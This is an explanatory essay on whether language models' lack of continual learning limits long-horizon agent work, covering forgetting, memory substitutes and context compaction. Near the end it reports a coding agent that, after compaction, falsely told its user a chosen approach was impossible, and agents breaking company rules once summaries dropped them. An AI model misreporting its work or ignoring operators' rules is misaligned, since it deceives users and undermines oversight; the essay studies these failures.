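# Why large language models are said to lack cognition, and whether that limits their use in long-horizon work

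## What the claim says and what its terms mean

A large language model (here, a model) is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then train further to answer questions, reason and act. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Companies also sell models as agents, which use tools such as a browser or a code editor to carry out work over many steps. People in the field disagree about how much of a person's job an agent can take over. Some hold that models lack parts of cognition that ordinary jobs require, and that an agent will not do an employee's work until models have those parts.

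The best-known version of this view comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla. He joined Anthropic in May 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the "year of agents" would really be a decade. "They're cognitively lacking," he said, "and it's just not working." He compared agents to an employee or intern one would hire. Nobody gives such a person's work to Claude or Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), he argued, because the agents aren't intelligent enough, aren't multimodal enough (they handle images and sound less well than text), can't operate a computer as a person does, and lack continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience during use, without further training by the developer.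 He said you can't tell an agent something once and expect it to remember.

The listed abilities are only loosely related. More training of the familiar kind could plausibly teach models to use computers and understand images better, and "intelligence" is too broad to identify a specific gap. Continual learning differs from the others because models lack it as a result of how developers build and run them.

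Patel asked Karpathy which part of human intelligence the models most fail to reproduce, and Karpathy answered by comparing them to parts of the brain. He likened the transformer, the network design behind current models, to cortical tissue because it picks up patterns in almost any kind of data. The reasoning that newer models write out before they answer reminded him of the prefrontal cortex. He saw no obvious counterpart to the amygdala or to the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly in people, and he thought engineers could perhaps skip the cerebellum. He said that not all the brain parts are "checked off yet", but he called the analogies imperfect and doubted that anyone should be building a copy of a brain. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that this was the wrong type of answer, because he wanted to know which capabilities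 are missing and Karpathy had named parts of the brain. That objection seems right, since a missing hippocampus matters to an employer only if it makes the agent forget information it needs for the work.

The forecast of a decade is less firm than the list. Karpathy called the problems tractable but difficult. When Patel asked why ten years and not one or fifty, he cited about 15 years of seeing how predictions in the field turned out and said that, averaging over them, "it just feels like a decade to me". Fortune (2025) quotes him as writing afterwards that ten years should count as a "very bullish timeline" for AGI, artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system that can do any economically valuable task at human level or better. It isn't entirely clear whether the decade is his estimate for AGI in that sense or for something more like a competent intern. Zvi Mowshowitz thought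 ten years was slow for AGI and "an eternity" for useful agents, and guessed that Karpathy's standard for an agent was so high that it nearly amounted to AGI.

Karpathy's opinion of coding agents changed quickly. In a February 2026 post that Willison (2026) reproduces, he wrote that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", with a number of caveats. Robert Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes this as a complete reversal. That description slightly overstates the change, since Karpathy had already called the early agents extremely impressive in the October interview and said he used them daily, and the February post is about programming, not about hired staff in general. The post does suggest that he had misjudged the pace of progress, at least for code.

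### How a model and an agent work

According to Jessica Coacci (2025), in *As workers fear for AI job cuts*, the consulting firm McKinsey built an agent that monitors an email address for project proposals from potential clients. A person checks the agent's output, and review time fell from 20 days to two. The sketch below uses a generic agent of this kind to make the terms easier to follow; McKinsey's own may differ in its details.

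A large language model is a neural network with a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how strongly one unit of the network acts on another. The weights start out random. During pre-training, an algorithm runs enormous amounts of text through the network and adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Whatever the model has learned about grammar, accounting vocabulary or how proposals usually read is stored in the weights.

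Reinforcement learning comes after that. The model makes many attempts at a task, the attempts are scored, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring ones more likely. Karpathy gives the example of a maths problem on which three attempts in a hundred reach the correct answer. Training then makes every token in those three more likely, including the wrong turns, which is why he calls the method terrible, though better than what came before. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the weights stay frozen once the developer releases the model, so nothing a client writes or a manager corrects will change them.

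When a proposal arrives by email, the scaffold, the ordinary software around the model, assembles a text from the firm's instructions, a list of tools and the email. This text goes into the context window, which holds the text a model can take into account at one time. The model produces a continuation, perhaps a request to open the attachment. The scaffold opens the attachment, adds its contents to the window and runs the model again. The next continuation might be a request to search past projects, and the one after that a draft assessment for the human reviewer.

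Many engineers use the word "agent" to mean only that loop. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a blog note that borrows the interview's title, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out that Karpathy was using the word in a more demanding sense, to mean a replacement for a human worker. Willison agreed that no such replacement would arrive in 2025, but said that coding agents that were very good at running tools in a loop were already here. Some of the disagreement over "the year of agents" is therefore about what "agent" means.

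Suppose the reviewer sends the draft back to say that the firm no longer takes projects in a certain country. The model can act on this correction while it is in the context window. Adapting in this way, without any change to the weights, is called in-context learning. But the scaffold starts a fresh window for the next proposal, so the correction is lost unless the scaffold saved it as a note and adds the note to the new window, whereas a junior analyst would need to be told only once. Chatbots that seem to remember their users rely on the same method. Transformer gives the example of Claude, which stores information from chats in a separate database and looks it up when needed.

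Karpathy compares what is in the weights to a hazy recollection of something one read a year ago, and what is in the context window to working memory. Patel quantified the difference using a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights and about 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 16 bits per weight, the model has 1.12 trillion bits of storage, or roughly 0.07 bits for each training token. For each token in the context window, it stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results, some 35 million times as much. This ratio overstates the window's advantage because no single word carries 320 kilobytes of information, and Zvi Mowshowitz adds that most training tokens contain little that is new. Still, a model asked about a book often gives a roughly correct answer, and its answer gets much better when the relevant chapter is pasted into the window. The window's space is limited. In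 early 2026, several models offered one to two million tokens, and two million tokens is about 25 novels.

### Two senses of "cognition"

Cognition in the functional sense means abilities such as learning from a correction, remembering a client, planning a week's work, and judging whether a draft is good enough to send. An outsider can check for each of these by looking at the work. People also use the word for conscious experience, or for "real understanding" as opposed to skilled imitation, and those are much harder to check for.

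Karpathy's claim is functional. An employer would notice if an intern lacked anything on his list, and he doesn't mention the intern's inner life. A system could pass his test without being conscious, and one that forgot every instruction overnight would fail even if it were conscious.

The distinction is less clear in the case of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that language models lack a model of the world themselves and mimic people who have one. Sutton attaches a behavioural test to this claim, although it sounds like a complaint about real understanding. He says a model can give a sensible answer when asked what will happen next, but does not change if something else happens. Patel replied that models do change course within a context window, for instance by dropping a bad approach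 to a maths problem halfway through and starting again, but Sutton was not persuaded. They disagree about how a system behaves after a surprise, and experiments can provide evidence about that.

Critics disagree about what is missing. For Patel it is continual learning, which he told Sutton all mammals have and AI systems do not. For Sutton it is a goal in the outside world and a model of that world that the system learns from its own experience and uses to plan. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast, he said that AI research had essentially no system that both learns such a model and plans with it. Programs that play Go do plan, but their designers give them the rules. Javed, Sutton's former student and now co-founder of his company, adds that people build their own abstractions from experience and plan with those, a skill he finds totally missing in current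 systems.

The remedies differ accordingly. Karpathy expects that in ten years developers will probably still train giant neural networks by much the same basic procedure, but with better data, hardware and algorithms. Sutton thinks language models are the wrong place to start. Javed doubts that anyone could simply add the learning algorithms he has in mind to an existing model, and thinks a new model would have to learn with them from the beginning.

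### The argument in four steps

Karpathy made his claim on a podcast and did not set out premises, so the argument below for its strong form is a reconstruction. In it, "employee-level work" means work that a manager hands over as they would to a hired person, who learns the job, keeps track of it and needs little supervision.

1. Employee-level work needs certain capacities, such as learning on the job.
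2. Current models lack those capacities.
3. Nothing outside the model, whether notes, tools, a scaffold or a supervisor, can stand in for them.
4. So employee-level work stays out of reach until developers build the capacities into the models.

The conclusion follows if the three premises hold, but it doesn't establish when continual learning will be solved. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that the field would solve it "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the problem may be easier than it looks. Both could accept the argument and still reject Karpathy's estimate of a decade. Any one of the premises could also be false, even if the other two are true.

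The premise that the work needs these capacities is close to true by definition if "employee-level" means work by somebody who learns the job. But employers mostly pay for results, and some jobs may need little learning once a worker has the routine. Karpathy gives the example of call centres, where the tasks are short, similar and purely digital, with little surrounding context. Even there, he expected AI to take about 80% of the volume at first and pass the rest to people, who would also supervise the AIs. Transformer quotes Mowshowitz as saying that models stuck near current levels without continual learning would still have a "transformational impact". He may well be right, and the premise could still hold, because a technology can change the economy by doing large parts of many jobs without doing all of any one job.

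One objection to the premise is that models already have these capacities in part. In-context learning is the obvious example. Karpathy himself thinks a network may run something like a small training loop internally as it processes its context. He recalled a paper in which a network that received pairs of numbers lying on a line worked out the next value much as a standard fitting procedure would. Some deployed systems also change their weights. Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its Tab autocomplete model based on what its users do. In the Sequoia Capital podcast, Javed accepted this as continual learning, but an inefficient form of it, because each update pools data from thousands of users or more and none of them can teach a private copy something specific. A manager would want this kind of individual teaching.

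Karpathy leaves unstated the premise that nothing outside the model can substitute for continual learning, and this premise looks the least secure. Zvi Mowshowitz, following Amodei, argues that everything an agent needs to know could in theory go into the context window, and that developers have so far done remarkably little to imitate continual learning this way. He adds that enough effort elsewhere can make up for any single deficit. The publication Transformer is less hopeful, comparing the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories, tattoos clues on his body and can only ever check his notes.

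How useful notes are presumably depends on the job. The rule about the excluded country fits in a sentence, and a scaffold can supply it every time. Over two years, an analyst also gets a sense of which proposals a particular partner at the firm will want to pursue, and that may not fit in any note somebody would think to write. Nobody would call McKinsey's agent an employee, and a person supplies that kind of judgement at the end, but the firm still cut its review time by nine tenths.

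## Learning from experience on the job

A new analyst at the consulting firm makes mistakes in her first month that she no longer makes in her sixth, and nobody has to write down most of what she learns. The firm's agent reads its hundredth proposal with the same weights as its first, and all it has from the previous 99 is what a person or a program saved.

Transformer explains that training a network on something new overwrites what its weights already encode, an effect that researchers call catastrophic forgetting and first saw in toy networks more than 35 years ago. This is why developers don't simply run a few more rounds of training after each corrected draft, adjusting the weights until the corrected version becomes the likely one.

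The cause lies in how training computes each step. An algorithm measures the error on the current material, works out the gradient (the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise that error fastest) and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. Write $L_{new}$ for the error on the new material, $L_{old}$ for the error on everything the network learned earlier, and $\eta$ for the size of the step. One step on the new material then changes the old error by roughly

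$$\Delta L_{old} \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_{old} \cdot \nabla L_{new}$$

When the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the new lesson also reduces the old error. When they conflict, the old error rises, and the procedure doesn't correct for this because it computes only the new error. Some conflict is hard to avoid because the same weights are used for bookkeeping, French grammar and the firm's list of excluded countries. Erden and Faltings, in *A Proposal for Networks Capable of Continual Learning*, likewise conclude that networks trained by gradient descent cannot preserve their past responses when their weights change. They propose a different kind of network that can, though they have demonstrated it only on a simple simulated environment and on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

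Brains seem to avoid the problem by dividing the work between two regions. According to Transformer, the hippocampus stores new memories in groups of neurons that overlap little, while the neocortex changes slowly, more like an artificial network. Karpathy presumably had this in mind when he asked where the model's hippocampus was.

Developers can limit the damage by mixing old material in with the new, which puts $L_{old}$ back into the calculation. They can continue training from the existing weights with only a sample of the old data. As a reader's comment under the article points out, Transformer therefore exaggerates when it says that updating a model means retraining it on everything it had already learned plus the additions. But a client who wants to teach an agent one new rule doesn't have the developer's training data to sample from.

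Even a developer that knew how to let a deployed model keep learning might freeze its weights, for reasons unrelated to forgetting. Millions of people share one model, and the publication *Transformer* points out that if every chat changed it, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist. The computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos in January 2026 that the safety tests developers run before release might no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning afterwards. Stephanie Chan's keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) raises the same problem for alignment, since many existing techniques assume a single model that does not change.

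### Patel's saxophone and Karpathy's sleep

Patel (2025) made the case for continual learning in a June essay, before he interviewed Karpathy. He described spending over a hundred hours on small tools for his show that used models to tidy up transcripts, pick clips to post and help write essays. These short text-in, text-out tasks ought to suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. He was more bothered that the results stayed at five, because he could change the instructions but couldn't give the model general feedback that it would build on.

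Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. A student tries to play once and makes a mistake, so the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the instructions and has to play Charlie Parker without any practice. When he fails too, the teacher improves the instructions for a third student. Patel argued that this would never work, however good the instructions became, because a child learns the instrument by blowing into it, listening and adjusting.

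Patel saw this kind of adjustment within a session. When writing an essay with a model, he would reject its first few paragraphs and paste in his own versions, and after about four paragraphs its suggestions became good. The model lost all of that when the session ended, whereas his human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what the audience liked and what excited him. He concluded that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. His test case was an AI video editor that, after six months, understands the channel as well as a human editor would.

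The saxophone example makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is. Playing an instrument is a physical skill that is hard to convey in words, and the students in the story are beginners, whereas a model starting work at a consulting firm can already read a contract and write a decent assessment. It mostly lacks local knowledge, some of which fits easily into a note. The transcripts are better evidence for Patel because that task involved language, so the notes should have worked. But they reflect one user's experience with the models of mid-2025.

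Karpathy's explanation to Patel in *Andrej Karpathy* is that models have no equivalent of sleep. During the day, he said, he builds up something like a context window of what has happened. Overnight the window is cleared, and some process distils part of its contents into the weights of his brain. Models always restart with zero tokens in the window and without this distillation, so he was unconvinced when Patel suggested that continual learning might simply emerge if developers trained models across many linked sessions.

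He also sketched what an equivalent might look like. The system would go back over the day's events, analyse them at length, generate practice material from them and train on it. Each user might have a separate network or, to use fewer resources, a small set of changes to a shared one. Generating the practice material is itself difficult. The episode summary gives model collapse, in which a model trained on its own output loses variety, as Karpathy's reason why models can't yet learn the way people do.

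### What the Llama 3 ratio measures

Patel's ratio of about 35 million to one, between what Llama 3 holds per token in its window and in its weights, seems to show how much richer learning in the window is. The window's side of the ratio is easy to account for. Each of the model's 80 layers saves a "key" and a "value" for every token, which later tokens use to find and read the earlier ones. Each key or value is a list of 1,024 numbers, and each number takes two bytes:

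$$80 \times 2 \times 1{,}024 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes} \approx 320 \text{ kilobytes}$$

That is 2.6 million bits, against 0.07 bits in the weights for each training token.

The two numbers measure different things, however. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to specify any token. The other 2.6 million bits are intermediate results, stored so that the model doesn't have to recompute them from its weights and the text. The figure of 0.07 bits is an average over a training set in which a common fact may appear thousands of times and a rare one once, so it doesn't measure how well the model remembers any particular page.

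The ratio does support Karpathy's comparison of the context window to working memory and the weights to a hazy recollection. It also shows why nobody can keep everything in the window forever. With Llama 3's design, a million tokens of working state would fill about 328 gigabytes, more than twice the space of the weights. But the ratio doesn't measure how long anything lasts, which is what matters to an employer.

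### What the substitutes can carry over

A long context window is the most direct substitute, since the scaffold can keep earlier proposals and the reviewer's comments on them in the context. This preserves the full detail, including things that nobody thought worth noting. If the analyst reads and writes 30,000 tokens a day, a window of two million tokens holds about 67 working days, or roughly three months. After that, some of the text has to be removed. The added computation becomes noticeable long before then, because the standard design compares each new token with all the tokens before it. Developers are working to reduce it, and Karpathy mentioned DeepSeek's sparse attention, which compares each token with only part of the earlier text.

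Notes, which the scaffold saves and adds to later windows, are far cheaper. A skill file is a similar record of a procedure, such as the steps for checking a client's credit, sometimes with working code. The scaffold loads it when it is relevant to a task. Notes preserve facts, rules and routines indefinitely. A manager can read and correct them, and they still work when the developer replaces the model. But they leave out whatever the writer failed to notice or couldn't put into words. Patel found that even Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would undo a hard-won optimisation after summarising a session, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

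A model can also give a note too much weight. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, treated notes at the start of its context window as important even when they were irrelevant to the task. Claude ignored the author's irrelevant "apple note", while Kimi always brought it up. The essay predicts that better models and explicit training will fix much of this. That seems plausible, because the information is already present and the model only has to judge whether it matters.

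Retrieval is used when a collection of notes no longer fits in the context window. The scaffold stores past cases in a database, searches it when a new task comes in, and adds the closest matches to the window. Web search in ChatGPT works on the same principle. A firm can therefore keep every proposal it has received, but the agent benefits only from what the search finds, which is usually whatever resembles the query. Suppose one partner no longer wants logistics clients after a bad project, and a new proposal arrives from a freight company that describes itself as a software business. The record of the bad project may share few words with the proposal, so the search may miss it, whereas an experienced colleague would make the connection without looking anything up.

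Periodic fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller set of examples, is the only one of these substitutes that changes the weights. A developer might collect successful sessions from thousands of users and train the next version on them. According to *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, this could produce very strong coding agents and still not automate whole jobs. The essay distinguishes a "world model", general knowledge of how things work, from a "world state", knowledge of the current situation. Monthly retraining improves the world model but does not supply recent facts, such as that the client called yesterday and moved the deadline.

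A firm can also fine-tune for itself. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Karpathy suggested as a possible form for his per-person changes. It leaves each original weight matrix $W$ as it is and trains a correction, so that the model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. A matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 has about 67 million entries. If $B$ is 16 columns wide and $A$ is 16 rows high, the correction has about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. Transformer compares it to a sticky note in a cookbook, and says that a whole set of such corrections takes up about as much memory as a short phone video.

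The original weights don't change, so the firm can always remove the correction and restore the old model. But Transformer adds that the method handles small updates better than large changes in skill. It also needs a set of examples, and a manager who corrects an agent once has supplied only one. A correction trained for one model doesn't fit its successor either, so the firm would have to keep the examples and retrain with every upgrade. Still, a few hundred past proposals marked with the partner's decisions might well teach a model the sense of the partner's taste that notes miss, if that taste stayed the same across those decisions.

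### Whether agents use what they have stored

All of these methods assume that an agent will act on its stored experience. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* by tampering with the experience and checking whether performance changed. They used four existing memory systems with 13 models in nine test environments, ranging from quiz questions to shopping websites. The models' weights stayed frozen. The memory systems store full step-by-step histories of earlier attempts and short general lessons that a model has drawn from them.

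The researchers shuffled the steps of the histories, emptied them, or replaced them with histories of unrelated tasks. They also blanked the lessons, garbled them, replaced them with irrelevant remarks ("Art expresses human creativity and emotion"), or filled the space with symbols. If an agent depends on what it has stored, this damage should affect its results.

Damaging the histories lowered success rates sharply. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, GPT-5.2 succeeded 75.4% of the time with intact histories of the system's own earlier runs and 47.0% with shuffled ones. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight Chinese model, fell from 78.4% to 47.8% when irrelevant histories replaced the human-written examples in its store, but scored 77.6% when meaningless symbols replaced its lessons instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 started at 53 on a question-answering test and scored between 47 and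 56 after researchers altered its lessons in different ways. Bigger models did better overall but were no more sensitive to the lessons.

The strangest result comes from ReasoningBank, a system that stores only lessons. Removing the lessons lowered the success rate on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with symbols made little difference and sometimes helped slightly. The agents apparently got most of the benefit of the lessons without their content. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the mere presence or layout of a block of text may have an effect.

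In some cases, an agent succeeded without lessons but failed with them. One task required the agent to say what refund to expect on a cancelled order, including the shipping fee. The agent considered opening the order to check, but recalled a stored lesson against doing so when the total was visible, so it reported the visible total and failed. With two smaller Qwen models, lessons that distracted the agent from its task caused 61% to 87% of such failures, depending on the website.

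These results weaken the idea that an agent can condense a year's work into a page of lessons, but they are less damaging to notes in general. The study's lessons were advice such as looking up an exact name when search results conflict, which a capable model would probably do anyway. A note such as "We no longer take projects in this country" is different because the model can't guess it. The test with garbled lessons was also mild, since they stayed partly readable, though the tests with symbols and irrelevant remarks were not. A shuffled history can mislead an agent as well as fail to help it, so the 28-point drop for GPT-5.2 shows how much agents follow their histories, which may be more than they gain from them.

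The asymmetry is still awkward in practice because agents make the best use of the kind of memory that takes up the most room. ExpeL, one of the four systems, retrieves at most two full histories for an ALFWorld task, which is a small household puzzle. Two full histories of a month-long consulting project would be much longer.

### Whether the gap matters as much as Patel thinks

Anthropic's leaders have been the most prominent optimists. Dario Amodei suggested in August 2025 that continual learning was easier than it looked, and in February 2026 Patel pressed him with the example of the video editor. According to Stellar Moments' summary of the conversation, Amodei thought the problem might not really exist, because models generalise so broadly from their training. On this view, a model could know so much about editing in general, and take in so much about the channel from its context window,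 that it would have little left to learn on the job.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes a related argument by analogy to flight. Engineers built aeroplanes without learning how to flap wings, and large context windows, good retrieval and better base models may likewise reach the goal by another route. The essay concedes that the model itself stays frozen under all of these schemes. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI went further, writing that developers only need to keep scaling their systems to get something indistinguishable from human learning. Results from Zhao and colleagues give some reason to doubt this prediction, because larger models did not make better use of condensed experience.

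Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments under Patel's essay. He agreed with much of it, including a date of around 2032 for the most dramatic changes. But he thought that weaknesses other than the inability to learn on the job held models back on most useful tasks. He wrote in mid-2025 that in software engineering they couldn't match a person who had three hours, usually because they were poor agents or got confused. He guessed that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would be enough for Patel's transcripts and clips, and that nobody had yet packaged it as an easy feature.

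The progress of coding agents since then supports him. Karpathy wrote in February 2026 that they had basically started working in December. Their weights were still frozen, so the lack of continual learning can't have been what was stopping them. This doesn't refute Patel, who allowed that software engineering might suit summaries and notes better than other work because it is so text-based. The progress may even make his complaint more pressing, since an agent that no longer gets confused after three hours can stay in a job long enough for its failure to learn to become noticeable.

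Greenblatt also disputed that humans learn in a fundamentally different way from models. He thought people mostly notice that something went well or badly and then adjust, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models judge their own work less reliably and need many more examples per lesson, but he regarded both as differences of degree that were already shrinking. If he is right, there may be no single moment when continual learning is "solved". Another commenter, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, also expected gradual progress, with developers fine-tuning models every week and eventually every day. He gave even odds of flexible learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, mainly because he expected AI to speed up the research.

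### Sutton and Javed's alternative

Richard Sutton objects to the term "continual learning". "All learning is continual," he told Sequoia Capital in 2026, and he thinks the field needs a special phrase only because it has got used to systems that stop learning. He and Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience for as long as they run.

Their main argument is what they call the big world hypothesis. The world is vastly more complicated than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only approximate it. An approximation that suits one part of the world will be wrong in another, so it has to keep changing as the agent's circumstances change. They call synthetic data (computer-generated training material) "a big mistake", presumably because it comes from a simulator or model that is much smaller than the world.

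The hypothesis describes office work convincingly. No training set contains the preferences of a partner who joined last month, and a bigger one next year won't contain those of the partner who joins after her. But the hypothesis does not establish that the updates have to go into the weights, because a well-kept file can also be updated as the world changes. Sutton and Javed's conclusion also requires that some of what an agent needs can't be written down in a form it can use. Patel's saxophone example and the study by Zhao and colleagues both support that claim but don't prove it.

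Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm from his group. The algorithm keeps resetting a small share of a network's least useful units to random values during training. This addresses a related problem, in which a network gradually loses the ability to learn anything new after long training. Preserving old knowledge is a further step, and no public demonstration on a model the size of those in commercial use yet supports Sutton's claim. Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain.

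Karpathy had doubts about starting over in this way. He told Patel that a newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, so evolution must have built in a great deal before any learning began. He regards pre-training on internet text as a "crappy" but practical stand-in for evolution. Patel replied on Sutton's behalf that evolution seems to supply a method for acquiring knowledge more than the knowledge itself, and that current models lack such a method. Karpathy partly agreed. He said pre-training both fills a network with facts and develops the circuits it uses for in-context learning, and that the facts may be getting in the way.

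### What developers had shipped by late 2026

Google has published the best-known attempts to build learning into the model. Its Titans design, from December 2024, runs a small memory network next to the main model. When the input is surprising, the small network immediately updates its weights, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning, from November 2025, arranges a model's layers by how quickly they update, so that fast layers can absorb new information at once and slow ones keep what the model already knew.

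HOPE, a model built on the second idea, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a leading commercial model. According to Transformer, Google tested how well HOPE retained memories but not whether it could pick up new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought HOPE probably just forgot a little less. Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead author, said HOPE might be enough for continual learning but that he doubted it.

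The products are more conservative. Chatbots keep databases of facts about their users, coding agents keep files of notes, and Google's Vertex AI platform lets businesses train LoRA corrections for Gemini. Cursor's autocomplete, which retrains on what its users do, remains the clearest case of a widely used product that keeps learning, and it learns from all its users together. Amodei told the columnist Ross Douthat in February 2026 that deployed agents had fixed weights and did not learn continuously. By early December no leading laboratory appeared to have released a general model that changes its weights in response to one customer's corrections as it works.

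Sholto Douglas's forecast therefore looks wrong if read naturally, with less than a month of the year left. He made it on the *No Priors* podcast, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026), and the phrase "in a satisfying way" allows a looser reading. Somebody who cares only about results could argue that bigger context windows and better notes are satisfying enough. They are enough for the rule about the excluded country, since a user can now tell many products such a rule once and expect them to remember it. Patel's video editor is a fairer test of what "solved" ordinarily means, and no product on sale has publicly passed it.

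## Keeping a long task on course: context, memory and accumulating errors

Patel's video editor would have to carry what it learned from one video to the next. It would also have to finish each video without losing track of what it was doing, which an agent can fail to do even when it has nothing new to learn. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents, separates three properties that people often conflate when they treat this as a question about the size of the context window. A task's horizon is the number of actions it takes to get from start to finish. Context length is the size of the model's context window. Memory is whether information from one step or session remains available later, and it depends on the whole system, including the scaffold.

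Context window size, lasting memory and task length can each vary while the others stay fixed. An agent could reconcile a year of accounts, entry by entry, in a very small window if the scaffold kept the running balance. A chatbot that stores its users' dietary requirements has lasting memory, though it may only ever get short tasks, such as writing a recipe. So a long task doesn't always need a large window, and having one helps only if the agent uses its contents.

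### A decision lost in a coding session

*Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) traces one failure of this kind closely. The researchers found it among coding sessions that an internal tool generates in bulk, and nobody had planned it. The agent ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model whose written reasoning the researchers could read in full. Claude Sonnet played the user, who complained that text copied from a terminal had stray line breaks and trailing spaces. The user asked the agent to find the cause, get one case working through an ordinary extension to the Pi coding program, and report what an extension could not do.

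The agent had to investigate unfamiliar code, and everything it read went into a context window of 176,128 tokens. It worked out how to do exactly what the user wanted and settled on that approach. Before the agent had built anything, the scaffold compacted the context, replacing the older part with something shorter to make room. The agent then delivered a workaround instead and falsely told the user that the approach it had chosen earlier was impossible.

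To test whether compaction was the cause, Woolford and Suzuki repeatedly restarted the session from just before it. With compaction switched off and a larger window, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs. They then tested three compaction methods in 35 runs each. Pi's default has the model write a summary. The pi-vcc extension shortens the record by fixed rules. The researchers' own method also uses fixed rules, but it keeps every user message and everything the agent said to the user word for word, and it lists the kinds of content it has removed. The agent kept its direction about twice as often with this method as with either of the others.

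The agent had stated its decision only in its reasoning, which Pi's summariser doesn't receive. The researchers' method lets the agent search its old reasoning, but it still beat the other methods with that search blocked. Apparently the agent could often infer what it had intended from what it said and did next. This is one case with a small model, and the researchers designed the winning method, so the factor of two may not hold elsewhere, though they found the same advantage with a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra. Users of coding agents also report similar problems after compaction, such as agents reviving approaches they had rejected, redoing finished work, or acting on plans the user hasn't approved yet.

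### What a summary leaves out

No summary can be safe for every purpose. *KVMem* (2026) gives a short argument for this. Let $H_1$ and $H_2$ be two different histories and $C$ the compaction. Because $C$ discards something, it is possible that

$$C(H_1) = C(H_2), \quad H_1 \neq H_2$$

Two different histories can have the same summary. If a later question has a different answer for each history, an agent that has only the summary can't tell which answer is right. Suppose a client confirms a budget in one possible email thread and confirms the same budget "before tax" in another. "Client confirmed the budget" is a fair summary of either thread. Whoever writes the summary would need to know in advance that tax will matter in order to mention it. An agent that can look up the original emails avoids the problem, as long as something prompts it to look.

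Standing instructions are especially easy to lose because they are old and have little to do with the current step. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tests this in nine scenarios. In each one, the agent receives a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, and then does a stretch of harmless work. After a compaction, it gets a request that it can't fulfil without breaking the rule. With the full history in view, none of the seven models broke a rule. After a single compaction, they did so in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Every violation involved a rule that had not survived in the summary, and agents broke 38% of such rules.

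Chen also had some models act on other models' summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used DeepSeek's, so its low rate came from better summaries rather than a stronger tendency to follow rules. Models mostly still followed general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, because training had already instilled them. The rules they stopped following were arbitrary ones set by a particular organisation, like the consulting firm's rule about the excluded country.

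This failure is easy to fix. When the scaffold copied the rule back into the context after each compaction, using about 47 tokens, violations returned to zero. Rules in the system message, a block of instructions that scaffolds normally preserve, did not decay. The 30% also reflects a harsh test, since Chen gave the summariser a tight word limit. As that limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%. But the fix works only for things that somebody has marked as a rule beforehand, and nobody had marked the decision in the Pi session because the agent made it during the work.

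There is also good evidence that agents can compact very often without doing worse. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol on long tasks that included repairing real software bugs, answering questions from several Wikipedia articles and serving simulated customers under company policies. They compared agents that kept their whole history with agents whose context was limited, commonly to between 16,000 and 50,000 tokens. Shortening the context reduced accuracy little or not at all. Performance on the software tasks did not collapse even when the agent took at most one action before starting a new context. The researchers were partly interested in saving money, since for three open-weight models each generated token costs 3.6 to 7 times as much with a window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000.

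A smaller context may even help. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes experiments on app, office and question-answering tasks in which agents' peak token use fell by 26% to 54% and their success rate rose. It also warns that a task can fail after a compaction for reasons unrelated to the compaction.

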